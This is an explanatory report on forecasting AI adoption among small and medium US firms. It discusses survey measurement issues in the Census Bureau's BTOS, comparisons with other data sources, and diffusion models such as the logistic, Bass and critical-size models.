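# Forecasting how fast AI spreads through smaller firms from past technology diffusion curves

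## What is forecast: firms, adoption rates and S-shaped curves

New technologies take years, and often decades, to spread through an economy. Economists call this spread diffusion and usually describe it by plotting the share of users against time. The resulting diffusion curve tends to be S-shaped, with a slow start, a faster middle and a levelling off at the end. The method goes back to the economist Zvi Griliches, who studied how American farmers took up hybrid corn, which yielded about 15 to 20% more than older varieties. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), Griliches fitted a curve to each region and used it to summarize the region's data as a starting date, a speed and a final level.

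A forecaster can apply the same method to artificial intelligence (AI) in businesses by measuring the share of firms that use AI now, assuming that the share will follow an S-shaped curve, and using an earlier technology, such as electric power or the internet, to estimate how fast it will rise. Large firms have usually adopted new technologies before small ones, so smaller firms need a separate forecast. Most mistakes in such forecasts start with imprecision about what counts as a firm, what counts as use, and how to average over firms of very different sizes.

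### Firms and size classes

A firm is a whole business, and an establishment is a single place of business, such as one shop or plant. The Bureau of Labor Statistics distinguishes the two in *Business Employment Dynamics*, since a firm may have many establishments. A bakery chain with 30 shops and 12 employees in each appears once in a table of firms, as a business with 360 employees. In a table of establishments it appears 30 times, among establishments with 10 to 19 employees. This is because the official count by establishment, the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, ignores the parent company's total employment, as the bureau's *Establishment Size Data Available from QCEW* explains. A forecaster who mistakes the establishment table for the firm table will think that small businesses employ far more people than they do.

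A size class is a group of firms with a similar number of employees. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Data By Firm Size Class* has nine, from 1 to 4 employees up to 1,000 or more. The bureau also groups firms more broadly as small (1 to 49 employees), medium (50 to 249) or large (250 or more). Here, "smaller firms" means small and medium firms, those with fewer than 250 employees.

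Firms move between size classes, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics reclassifies them every quarter. A forecast for "firms with 5 to 9 employees in 2030" therefore covers whichever firms are that size in 2030, including some that have two employees today and some that do not exist yet. The adoption rate in a class can rise because new firms start out with the technology, even if no existing firm adopts it.

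### Adoption and depth of use

The adoption rate is the share of firms that use a technology at a given date, under a stated definition of use. For AI in the United States, the main source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. It covers nonfarm businesses with employees and receipts of at least $1,000, so it leaves out self-employed people without staff (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). The survey asks firms whether they used AI in the last two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share reporting use was 17 to 20%, and the share expecting to use AI was 20 to 23% (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

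The measured adoption rate depends heavily on how a survey defines use. Until the autumn of 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began to ask about "any of its business functions", which brought in marketing, administration and finance. The measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%, as the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows, though firms had hardly changed what they did. A forecaster who fitted one curve to both series would mistake the change of question for a burst of adoption.

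An adoption rate also treats all users alike. A plumbing business that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as one that has handed its scheduling, billing and customer messages to AI. The two differ in depth of use, which is how many functions, tasks or workers in an adopting firm use the technology. Depth is still modest for AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of adopting firms use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Workers use AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms use it in a business function, and each kind of use sometimes occurs without the other.

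Early diffusion studies already differed in what they measured. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) noted that almost no farmer planted all of his corn land with hybrid seed the first time he tried it, so the share of farmers who had tried the seed ran ahead of the share of land planted with it. Griliches's curves measure the share of land, so speeds taken from them combine how many farmers adopted the seed with how much of their land they planted with it. According to Stokey's *Technology Diffusion* (2020), Edwin Mansfield's study a few years later of twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railroads measured the share of firms instead. It included only the larger firms in each industry, so its speeds leave out the smaller firms this report is about.

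Economists often call adoption the extensive margin and depth, or how intensively each adopter uses a technology, the intensive margin. S-shaped curves fit adoption much better than depth. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, reports that earlier work by Diego Comin and co-authors on many technologies and countries found that the level of a technology usually doesn't follow the standard S-curve when the measure includes depth. Depth can therefore keep growing for decades after the adoption rate levels off.

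### Counting firms or counting employees

The firm-weighted adoption rate gives every firm the same weight. The employment-weighted rate weights each firm by its number of employees, so it is the share of employees who work in adopting firms, whether or not they use the technology themselves. In the United States the two rates can differ widely because firms and jobs are distributed so differently across firm sizes. The figures below, from Bureau of Labor Statistics data, appear in Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The adoption rates in the last column are invented for illustration.

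| Employees in the firm | Share of firms (%) | Share of employment (%) | Assumed adoption rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0 | 26.6 | 15 |
| 50–99 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 25 |
| 100–249 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 30 |
| 250 or more | 0.9 | 56.2 | 40 |

Firms with 1 to 49 employees are 95% of all firms but have 26.6% of the jobs, while firms with 250 or more are 0.9% of firms and have 56.2% of the jobs. Multiplying each assumed adoption rate by the share of firms in its row and adding the results gives a firm-weighted rate of about 16%. The same calculation with shares of employment gives about 31%, assuming that adopters within each row are no bigger than non-adopters. If every firm with 250 or more employees adopted and the rates for smaller firms stayed the same, the firm-weighted rate would rise by only half a percentage point, but the employment-weighted rate would rise to 65%.

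Real data show the same gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Both figures come from the same survey question. Larger gaps in the press usually have other causes too. Allen compares the 18% with an employment-weighted 78% from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of executives. But that survey's equally weighted figure is 69.4%, so weighting the answers by employment explains only about nine points of the difference. More than a quarter of its respondents come from firms with 250 or more employees, and all respondents choose from a list of seven kinds of AI, including autonomous vehicles and robotics.

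The firm-weighted adoption rate for the whole country is close to a rate for small firms and mostly reflects the very smallest, since about 57% of firms have fewer than five employees. For a forecast by firm size, it is safer to calculate a rate for each size class and apply the weights only at the end.

### The logistic curve

*Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) gives the two usual explanations for the S-shape. The first is that firms differ in how much they stand to gain, so as costs fall, the few with the most to gain adopt first, then the many in the middle, then the rest. The second is that firms learn from earlier users, so adoption speeds up as users multiply and slows when few non-users remain. According to *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, adoption follows this pattern "frequently, though not invariably".

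Several formulas produce an S. The one that Griliches and Mansfield used, and the usual choice since, is the logistic curve:

F(t) = K / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

Here F(t) is the adoption rate at time t (in years), and exp is the exponential function. K is the ceiling, the adoption rate at which the curve levels off. A larger b means faster adoption and a steeper S. Changing a shifts the whole curve earlier or later without changing its shape. The curve is steepest at t = −a/b, when it reaches half its ceiling.

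A change of scale turns the S-curve into a straight line, which is easier to work with. The odds of adoption are the number of adopters divided by the number of non-adopters, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds equal a + bt, so they rise by the same amount, b, every year.

If 20% of firms in a size class use AI, there are 80 non-adopters for every 20 adopters, so the odds are 20/80 = 0.25 and the log-odds are ln(0.25) = −1.39. If the speed is 0.4 a year, the log-odds a year later are −0.99. The odds are then exp(−0.99), or about 0.37, which gives an adoption rate of 0.37/(1 + 0.37) = 0.27, or 27%. The same steps give 36% after two years, 45% after three and 55% after four. The log-odds rise by 0.4 each year, while the yearly gain in percentage points grows from about seven to ten and then shrinks.

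Griliches gives a simple way to interpret the speed, b. Use takes about 4/b years to climb from 12% to 88%, because the log-odds of those shares are about −2 and +2. The climb takes about four years at a speed of 1.00, eight at 0.5, and ten at the 0.4 in the example.

When the ceiling K lies below 100%, the quantity that rises in a straight line is ln[F/(K − F)], in which the gap to the ceiling replaces the share of all non-adopters. If the class again starts at 20% with a speed of 0.4 but levels off at 60%, its adoption rate after one year is 26%, which would be hard to distinguish in a survey from the 27% above. After ten years it is 58%, 35 points below the 93% reached with a ceiling of 100%.

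Past diffusion curves also have no standard ceiling. Griliches found that by 1959 hybrid seed covered close to 100% of the corn land in most of the Corn Belt but only some 30 to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where it was not profitable on poorer land. He warned that the ceiling "is not unique or constant", since better hybrids or a better market for corn would move it. Stokey notes that Griliches chose the ceiling for each area by hand and that the fits were very good. This was manageable because the records ran from 1933 to 1956, by which time many areas had levelled off. A forecaster of AI in small firms has to choose the ceiling, K, using data from only the early part of the curve.

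### Stating the question

A forecast is usable if someone can later check it. For AI in smaller firms, it might predict what percentage of US nonfarm employer firms with 5 to 9 employees will report, in the last BTOS round of 2029, that they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. This specifies the country and size of the firms, the definition of use (including the survey wording and two-week window), and the date. The date matters because errors in the speed accumulate. In the example above, if the true speed were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the forecast would be off by two points after one year and by more than seven after three.

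The right measure of adoption depends on who will use the forecast. Economists estimating AI's productivity gains mostly want an employment-weighted rate and some measure of depth, since a firm with 5,000 employees adds more to output than one with five. A government planning training, advice or grants for small businesses needs the number of adopting firms in each size class, because it wants to know how many will still be without the technology when the programme starts. The choice matters in practice. The St. Louis Fed points out that several early papers took the low rates under the old BTOS question as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms, then asked what that implied for productivity.

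Griliches observed that tractors contribute more on large farms than on small ones, and expected innovations of this kind to widen existing income differences between regions. Whether AI similarly widens differences between firms is an open question. Allen finds it hard to tell from adoption rates alone whether the gains are going mainly to the largest firms or helping smaller ones compete, partly because a large firm, with more employees and functions, is more likely to have at least one use of AI to report.

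## Measuring how many smaller firms use AI now

A forecast by firm size starts from today's adoption rate in each size class. The best source for American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which covers a very large sample every two weeks and publishes rates for seven size classes. In the six surveys to 4 October 2026, 21% to 24% of firms in each class below 50 employees reported using AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 41% of firms with 250 or more. These figures need careful reading because the bureau has changed its question twice within a year and part of the movement from one survey to the next is noise.

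### How the bureau produces its figures

The U.S. Census Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year and divides it into six panels, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). It surveys one panel of about 200,000 every two weeks, so each business is surveyed every 12 weeks. Consecutive surveys therefore cover different firms, and part of any change between them comes from the switch of panel. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's running table of the results, shows the national rate dropping from 18.9% in late January 2026 to 17.5% in early February. But the panel surveyed in early February had reported 17.3% twelve weeks earlier, so its AI use had risen slightly. Averaging six consecutive surveys avoids this problem because the average includes each panel once.

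Answering is voluntary. Allen counts about 20,000 responses per survey in late 2025, roughly one for every ten businesses contacted. To compensate, the bureau reweights the answers by state, industry and three size groups (up to 4 employees, 5 to 19, and 20 or more). This does not correct the estimate if AI users are more or less likely to answer than similar businesses that don't use AI.

The bureau built the BTOS sample it used until July 2026 from its 2023 register of businesses, so the sample also left out firms founded later. Allen reports that younger firms, which also tend to be small, are active users of AI, so the BTOS probably understates AI use a little in the smallest size classes. It also shows any rise from new firms starting out with AI only after a delay.

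Respondents can also say that they do not know whether their business uses AI, as about 10 to 11% did in late 2025. The bureau includes them in the total when it calculates percentages. If 18% of all respondents say yes and 10% do not know, the share using AI among businesses that gave a definite answer is 20%. Either figure is valid, but a forecaster has to use the same one throughout.

Sampling error is small for the country as a whole but much larger for big firms. Firms with 250 or more employees supply only 2.2% of responses, or about 440 per survey. If 40% of them use AI, the 90% margin of error is nearly four percentage points either way, before accounting for weighting. Pooling six surveys reduces it to less than two points.

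Replacing a survey's sample can also make its trends harder to interpret. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes a chart, published by the investment firm Apollo Global Management in September 2025, in which AI use among the largest firms appeared to fall from about 14% in July to about 12% in August. The Census Bureau had replaced its whole sample on 14 July, which may explain some of the fall, and no lasting decline followed.

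### Two changes of question

Nathan Goldschlag reports in the Economic Innovation Group's newsletter that the national rate rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025 under the old question, which covered AI used "in producing goods or services". That narrow wording confused some respondents. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the bureau's account of its test interviews, in which some people thought the question did not apply to them because they did not see their business as a producer of goods or services. Others answered no but later in the interview described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

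The new question, about "any of its business functions", solved this but ended the old series. Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at Ramp, a corporate spending platform, supports the change but spoke to a Census economist who had opposed it because it meant starting again and losing track of growth since 2023. Because of a government shutdown, the bureau collected nothing from 6 October to 16 November 2025, so three surveys are missing between the last use of the old question and the first use of the new one, and the two series do not overlap.

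The resulting jump in the national rate, from about 10% to 17%, varied widely by industry and firm size. Allen reports that measured adoption rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, where a firm may well use AI in its office but not on its production line. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the rate rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026. Firms with 1 to 49, 50 to 99 and 100 to 249 employees had all reported similar rates under the old question, but differences by size became much clearer under the new one. The apparent gap between small and large firms therefore depends partly on which question is asked.

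The bureau changed the wording again for the collection that began on 19 October 2026. President Trump had signed an executive order in September that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government use, and the survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The bureau also changed the examples from technical ones, such as machine learning and voice recognition, to a list that includes generative SI for marketing and SI-powered forecasting or pricing. The unfamiliar name might lead some users to answer no, and the more practical examples might remind others to answer yes, so reported use could rise or fall as a result.

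Kent Applied's table gives the national path across this second break:

| Survey cycle, by end of the period that firms reported on | First survey (%) | Last survey (%) | Average of the cycle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 to 25 January 2026 | 17.3 | 18.9 | 17.9 |
| 8 February to 19 April 2026 | 17.5 | 19.8 | 18.9 |
| 3 May to 12 July 2026 | 19.5 | 21.5 | 20.8 |
| 26 July to 4 October 2026 (new sample) | 21.8 | 24.6 | 23.3 |
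| 18 October and 1 November 2026 (new wording) | 24.2 | 25.0 | – |

The new wording has not visibly reduced the share answering yes. The share went from 24.6% to 24.2% when the wording changed, but those figures come from different panels, and each panel's own share rose. The panel at 24.2% had been at 21.8% twelve weeks earlier, a gain of 2.4 points, and the next panel went from 22.4% to 25.0%, a gain of 2.6. Earlier in 2026, panels gained between 0.2 and 2.4 points over the same interval. Because growth had been speeding up, the new wording could still have lowered the share by up to a point.

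IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of businesses that did not know whether they used the technology rose to 13.9%, and adds that no one has established a link between this rise and the new name. The rise affects adoption rates calculated only from definite answers. If 25% of businesses answer yes, that rate is 27.8% when 10% do not know and 29.0% when 13.9% do not know, so a forecaster would record an increase even with no additional adopters.

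### Rates by size class

The most useful starting figures are Willison's averages of the six surveys to 4 October 2026, the last six before the bureau introduced the new name. These surveys cover each panel of the sample introduced in July exactly once.

| Employees in the firm | Firms using AI in any business function (%) |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3 |
| 5–9 | 21.1 |
| 10–19 | 22.1 |
| 20–49 | 23.8 |
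| 50–99 | 27.9 |
| 100–249 | 33.5 |
| 250 or more | 40.7 |

The rates are nearly flat up to 50 employees and rise with size above that. The smallest firms report slightly more use than those with 5 to 19 employees. One possible reason is measurement, since in a business of three people whoever answers the survey probably knows what the others do. Another is that many tiny firms are young. The differences among the four smallest classes are under three percentage points and may not be stable. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* describes use in a snapshot to 9 August as rising steadily with size, from about a fifth of the smallest firms to over a third of the largest. A forecast could start all firms with fewer than 50 employees at 22 to 23% with little loss of accuracy.

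The table's figures are also slightly out of date, because they average six surveys centred on the end of August. The national rate averaged 23.3% over that cycle and was 24.6% on 4 October. If AI use in the small size classes has grown at the national pace, a forecast that starts in October should begin about one percentage point above the table's figures for them.

In May 2026 the Census Bureau reported that AI use had increased since December among firms with at least 20 employees but had not changed significantly among smaller ones. That is weak evidence that adoption had stalled among small firms. The national rate rose 2.6 points over the surveys the bureau compared, from 17.2% to 19.8%. Firms with 50 or more employees are only 5% of all firms, so their rate would have had to rise by more than 50 points to produce that increase alone. Most of the growth must have come from firms with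 fewer than 50 employees. Use among the smallest firms was probably rising too slowly for the surveys to distinguish from noise over so short a period.

Growth then became easier to see. In the data to early May, fewer than 20% of firms with 1 to 4 employees used AI, and by the autumn their six-survey average was 23.3%. Willison's chart shows AI use rising in all seven size classes through the summer. The national average rose by 1.0 point between the first and second cycles in the table above, 1.9 points between the second and third, and 2.5 points between the third and fourth. The bureau replaced its sample just before the fourth cycle, but the readings on either side of the switch were close, at 21.5% and 21.8%, which suggests that the new firms did not cause the acceleration.

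The Census Bureau's article dates each survey by the day collection ended, while Kent Applied dates it by the last day that firms reported on, two weeks earlier. The bureau's 19.8% for 3 May is therefore the same figure as Kent Applied's 19.8% for 19 April. A forecaster who matched the two sources by date would find 19.5% for 3 May in Kent Applied's table and suspect an error.

### Why surveys from the same months gave 18%, 41% and 78%

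Near the end of 2025 three American surveys produced very different adoption rates, which Allen set side by side.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, December | Businesses, each counted equally | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 18 |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November | Individual workers | Generative AI for work | 41 |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November | Executives, with firms weighted by employment | Any of seven kinds of AI | 78 |

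Weighting by employment explains about 14 of the 60 points between the BTOS rate of 18% and the Survey of Business Uncertainty rate of 78%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that this weighting raises the BTOS rate to 32%. Executives in the Survey of Business Uncertainty gave an employment-weighted rate of 54% for large language models alone, the technology behind chatbots. Including the other kinds of AI on their list adds about 24 points, bringing the rate to 78%. The remaining 22 points reflect differences in who answered, how the question was worded and how the sample was drawn. This breakdown is rough because the BTOS question also covers more than language models.

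The makeup of the samples explains some of the remaining difference. Firms with 1 to 49 employees supply 90% of BTOS responses, close to their share of all firms, but only 38% of responses to the executives' survey. Executives may also know of AI uses that a bookkeeper filling in a Census form does not. Allen suggests that executives now face some pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, whereas soon after ChatGPT appeared, firms worried about security may have preferred not to mention it.

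Counting light use as adoption also raises the figure. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms actively use AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for only 1.5 hours a week on average.

The 41%, by contrast, is the share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs, whether or not their employer has adopted it. It can be higher than the firm-weighted rate because most people work for larger firms, which use AI more, and lower than the employment-weighted rate because not everyone in an adopting firm uses the technology. The two-week window in the BTOS probably explains little of the difference, since 35% of workers had used generative AI at work in the previous week, compared with 41% who had used it at all.

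Some published rates are higher still but are almost no help in measuring AI use among small firms. In *AI adoption in 2026*, the investor Nathan Benaich (2026) compares the BTOS with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use in at least one function. The McKinsey survey had 1,719 respondents from 97 countries, and 36% of them worked for organizations with revenue above $1 billion.

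### European figures

The European counterpart of the BTOS is a survey coordinated by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. It covers 157,000 enterprises with at least 10 employees, according to Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Because it leaves out the two smallest BTOS size classes, only the American rates for firms with 10 or more employees, from 22.1% to 40.7% in the table above, can be compared with its figures. A European forecast for shops, cafés and workshops with fewer than 10 employees needs another source.

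The wording differs too. European firms see a list of eight AI technologies, such as speech and image recognition, and report whether they use any of them for any business purpose. A respondent who would say no to a general question about AI may realize from the list that the firm's transcription software counts. Eurostat added the eighth technology in 2025, so even this series may have a break.

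Before the Census Bureau changed its question on AI use, the St. Louis Fed used the European survey to estimate what a broader question would have found in America. In Europe, about 4% of firms used AI to produce goods or services, and the share using it for any purpose was on average five times as large. Adopters most often used it for marketing and sales (35%) and organizing business processes (31%), while 21% used it in production. About 7% of American firms reported using AI in production in early 2025, so the European pattern implied that 34% used it for any purpose.

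When the broader Census question was introduced, only 17% of firms reported using AI. Production use had reached 10% by then, and the European pattern implied that 45% would report broader use, so the estimate was between two and three times too high. The St. Louis Fed found that Europe's exclusion of firms with fewer than 10 employees explains little of this gap. The October figures suggest this is because the smallest American firms report as much AI use as those with 10 to 49 employees. The list of technologies in the European survey is a likelier cause. The BTOS asks about AI in broad terms, which seems to miss uses that a list would bring to mind.

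An American rate of 22% for firms with 10 to 19 employees therefore cannot be compared directly with a European rate for similar firms. A gap between them could reflect the list, the time window or a real difference in AI use. Each series can be used to forecast its own later values, but the difference between them does not measure how far Europe is ahead or behind.

### Payment data

Companies that process business spending can measure AI adoption without a survey. Ramp publishes an index based on payments by the more than 85,000 businesses that use its platform, and counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product or service. The index was 46.6% in December 2025 and, according to Benaich, 55.9% in September 2026. Over the same period, the BTOS rate rose from about 18% to about 24%.

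Payment data have the advantage of arriving monthly and not depending on what a respondent knows or how a question is worded. The index also gives separate series for small, medium and large businesses. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, reports that AI has spread fastest among medium and large businesses, while its use among small ones has grown steadily but lags behind. It also finds that industry matters much more than size, with software and publishing firms far ahead of restaurants and builders.

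However, the index leaves out employees' use of free tools, AI features built into other software, and anything a business buys outside Ramp. Kharazian says it probably undercounts Google's Gemini, which many firms get through their Google Workspace plans. Small firms are perhaps more likely than large ones to rely on free tools, in which case payment data would overstate the adoption gap between them. The index can also overcount adoption, because it includes subscriptions that nobody uses.

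The larger problem is that Ramp's customers are not a representative sample of American businesses. Firms that choose a modern spending platform may well be quicker to buy other software. More than half of Ramp's customers paid for AI, not "more than half of all businesses," as the FRED Blog's summary puts it. Fewer than a quarter of all employer businesses reported using AI at all that month.

### Choosing a series and handling a break

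The BTOS series on "any business function" is the natural choice for forecasting how many smaller American firms will use AI, because the survey covers firms of all sizes in roughly their true proportions. Allen also recommends the survey for measuring the percentage of businesses that have adopted AI. A forecaster should take the level for each size class from a complete six-survey cycle, along with the bureau's published standard errors. According to a National Academies poster on the survey, the available data include rates by industry within each size class. These rates help when a forecast concerns, say, small builders, but each is based on few firms and is noisier.

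Ramp's index and the worker survey are better used to check the direction and speed of adoption. Log-odds make it possible to compare speed across sources with very different levels. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds of adoption rose by about 0.5 a year under the old BTOS question, from the start of 2024 to September 2025. They have risen at about the same rate under the "any business function" question, and did so in Ramp's index between December 2025 and September 2026. The agreement is partly luck, since each period is short and adoption in the BTOS has been speeding up. Workers' use of generative AI rose from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025, a slower rise of about 0.3 a year in log-odds, according to the data behind Allen's charts, the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Still, the choice among the three business series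 matters far more for the level of a forecast than for its speed.

That makes it possible to use readings from both sides of a break without pretending that they form a single series. The usual method is to fit one speed to all the data and let the level jump on the date of the change:

log-odds of F(t) = a + bt + cD

b is still the speed, D is 0 for surveys under the old question and 1 for those under the new one, and c is the size of the jump. The November 2025 change of question gives an estimate of c. The log-odds are −2.20 at 10% and −1.56 at 17.3%, a difference of 0.63 before rounding. The two readings were eight weeks apart, and ordinary growth at 0.5 a year would have added about 0.08 in that time, so the change of question accounts for about 0.56. Adding 0.56 to the log-odds of the 4.6% measured in early 2024 and converting back to a percentage gives 7.8%, a rough estimate of the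 share the broader question would have measured then.

Each size class needs its own c. Applying the national value of 0.56 to the largest firms' 12% in September 2025 gives about 19%, but the bureau measured about 30% a few months later, far more than ordinary growth could explain. Using a conversion from another survey is even riskier, as the St. Louis Fed's 34% showed. The method also assumes that the ratio between broad and narrow use stayed constant. If firms adopted AI for marketing and office work later than for production, the adjusted early figures will be too high and the estimated speed of adoption too low.

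The October 2026 change in wording calls for a more cautious adjustment, because Kent Applied's table has only two readings under the new wording, too few to estimate a jump for seven size classes. Until a full cycle of six readings is available, the safest starting point is the last cycle under the old wording, with the newer readings as a check. After that, a forecaster can compare each panel with its own answers twelve weeks earlier and include a jump only if the gains differ clearly from the previous year's. A forecast to be checked in 2029 should also state in advance how to treat further wording changes, since a jump like the one in November 2025 would move the measured rate by as much as a year or more of actual adoption.

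## Choosing a model of why large and small firms adopt at different times

Large American firms are nearly twice as likely as small ones to use AI. How that gap develops depends on what causes it. If AI is already profitable for most small firms but many don't know it, they will catch up as word spreads. If it is profitable only for firms above a certain size, small firms will adopt it only as it becomes cheaper or more useful. And if large firms have more departments in which someone might try it, a yes-or-no survey question would show a gap even between equally keen firms.

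Economists have modelled all of these, and also the possibility that firms adopt one after another because each adopter reduces what the next can gain. The models can produce nearly identical adoption curves for the whole economy, so a forecaster needs evidence on firms of different sizes to choose between them.

### Contagion

In a contagion model, a technology spreads like an infection, from firms that use it to firms that meet them. If firms meet at random, the number of meetings between a user and a non-user is proportional to the share of users times the share of non-users. With a ceiling of K, the adoption rate F then grows according to

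dF/dt = bF(1 − F/K)

To solve the equation, collect everything that contains F on one side. Since 1/[F(1 − F/K)] equals 1/F + 1/(K − F),

dF/F + dF/(K − F) = b dt

Integrating both sides gives

ln[F/(K − F)] = a + bt

where a depends on the starting level. This is the straight-line form of the logistic curve.

*Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (David, 2003) points out that Griliches used the logistic curve without giving a theory for it. Mansfield supplied the contagion argument in his 1961 study of twelve industrial innovations.

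Both found that adoption is faster where it is more profitable. Hybrid seed raised corn yields by about the same percentage everywhere, so it added twice as many bushels on land that yielded 60 an acre as on land that yielded 30. Farmers in high-yield areas switched faster. Switching was also faster where farms grew more acres of corn, since a farmer with more acres gains more from the same improvement. Griliches also argued that farmers need less time to notice a large gain than a small one.

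Mansfield measured an innovation's profitability by dividing the payback period that firms in an industry required of new investments by the payback period they reported for the innovation. According to Stokey, each extra unit of this ratio added 0.53 to the yearly speed. Suppose firms require an investment to pay for itself within four years. An innovation that does so in two years has a ratio of 2, and one that takes four has a ratio of 1. If the four-year innovation spreads at a speed of 0.4, the two-year one spreads at 0.93 and climbs from 12% to 88% of firms in about four years instead of ten. Innovations spread more slowly when they required a larger investment relative to firms' assets.

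Mansfield's equation fits its twelve innovations almost perfectly, but it has six estimated parameters, and the estimates are sensitive to a single outlier, tin cans. The innovations also took anywhere from 0.9 to 15 years to reach half the firms. A forecaster can rely on the direction of the effect more than on its size.

The contagion equation has no term for firm size and gives every potential adopter the same chance of adopting in a given year. The forecaster therefore has to add the size gap, usually by fitting one curve per size class with a common speed and different starting dates. The log-odds of adoption then rise at the same rate in every class. In the BTOS averages, the log-odds are −0.38 for firms with 250 or more employees and −1.26 for firms with 10 to 19, a difference of 0.88. At a speed of 0.5 a year and a ceiling of 100%, the smaller firms are less than two years behind.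 The gap in percentage points would widen from about 19 to 22 over the next year and a half and then narrow.

### The Bass model

On a logistic curve, a technology with no users never gains any. Frank Bass, who studied sales of new products, solved this in 1969 by letting some adopters act without any example to follow. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey the many models that descend from his equation:

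dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The coefficient p is the rate at which non-users adopt independently, and q measures how strongly existing users draw in others. If p is zero, the equation reduces to the logistic with a ceiling of 100%. If q is zero, there is no S: adoption is fastest on the first day and slows from then on. Starting from F = 0, the solution is

F(t) = (1 − exp(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)exp(−(p + q)t))

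and, when q is larger than p, the number of new adopters peaks at t = ln(q/p)/(p + q). With p = 0.02 and q = 0.4, for example, adoption reaches 2.4% after one year, 25% after five and 76% after ten, and the peak comes after about seven years.

The difference from the logistic matters most in early data. In this example, the log-odds rise by 0.93 between the first and second years, by 0.47 between the fifth and sixth, and by about 0.42 a year after that. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to the first two years would estimate a speed more than twice the long-run speed.

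The original Bass model also assumes that adopters never stop. Langrené and colleagues describe an extension by Guarnera and Sebastiani that subtracts a share of users who give up each year. If 10% of users do so in the example above, adoption levels off at about 77%, even though every firm is a potential user, because at that point as many firms stop each year as start. A survey that records only current AI use cannot distinguish a firm that has never tried the technology from one that has abandoned it.

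Like the logistic, the Bass equation does not include firm size. A forecaster can estimate p and q separately for each size class, or make them depend on firm characteristics, as Gatignon and co-authors did with national characteristics in a multi-country study. Large firms might have a higher p because they employ specialists who look for new tools, while small firms might rely more on the example of others. These estimates require long data series, because different pairs of p and q can produce nearly the same early curve.

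### A critical size that falls over time

Contagion models assume that the technology would benefit every potential adopter who knew about it. David questioned this even for hybrid corn. To get the most from the new seed, a farmer might need fertilizer tanks, a deeper water supply, better weed control and enough cash to buy new seed after a failed harvest. Large farms can afford these costs more easily, so a small farmer could be fully informed and still be right not to switch.

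David had made this argument in a 1966 study of the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for harvesting grain, in the American Midwest before the Civil War. A reaper cost the same whatever the size of the farm, but the labor it saved grew with the acreage, and renting one was difficult. Farmers with a lot of grain therefore bought first. Others followed as wages rose relative to the machine's price and as McCormick, the manufacturer, improved its design.

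In general, if a technology costs c a year and saves s per employee, a firm with z employees gains from it when sz is greater than c. The critical size is therefore

z* = c/s

Software that costs $5,000 a year and saves $50 a year per employee pays for itself at firms with more than 100 employees. If the cost falls by 30% a year while the saving stays the same, the break-even size is 70 employees after one year and 49 after two. It reaches 10 employees when 100 × 0.7^t = 10, so t = ln(10)/−ln(0.7) = 2.303/0.357, or about 6.5 years.

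The adoption rate at any date is the share of firms above the critical size. Firm sizes are very unequal, and a common approximation is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The economist Stephen Davies combined it with a falling threshold in a 1979 study of industrial processes. If the critical size starts at z₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate λ, its logarithm at time t is ln z₀ − λt. The share of firms above it is

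F(t) = Φ((μ − ln z₀ + λt)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Since Φ is itself S-shaped and its argument rises steadily with time, F(t) traces an S. Adoption passes 50% when the critical size reaches the median firm. The curve is steeper if costs fall faster (a larger λ) or if firms are more alike in size (a smaller σ).

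A lognormal distribution of firm sizes with a median of 4 employees and a σ of 1.6 is close to the American distribution, though it has too few very large firms. If the critical size starts at 100 employees and falls by 30% a year, this distribution gives the following adoption path.

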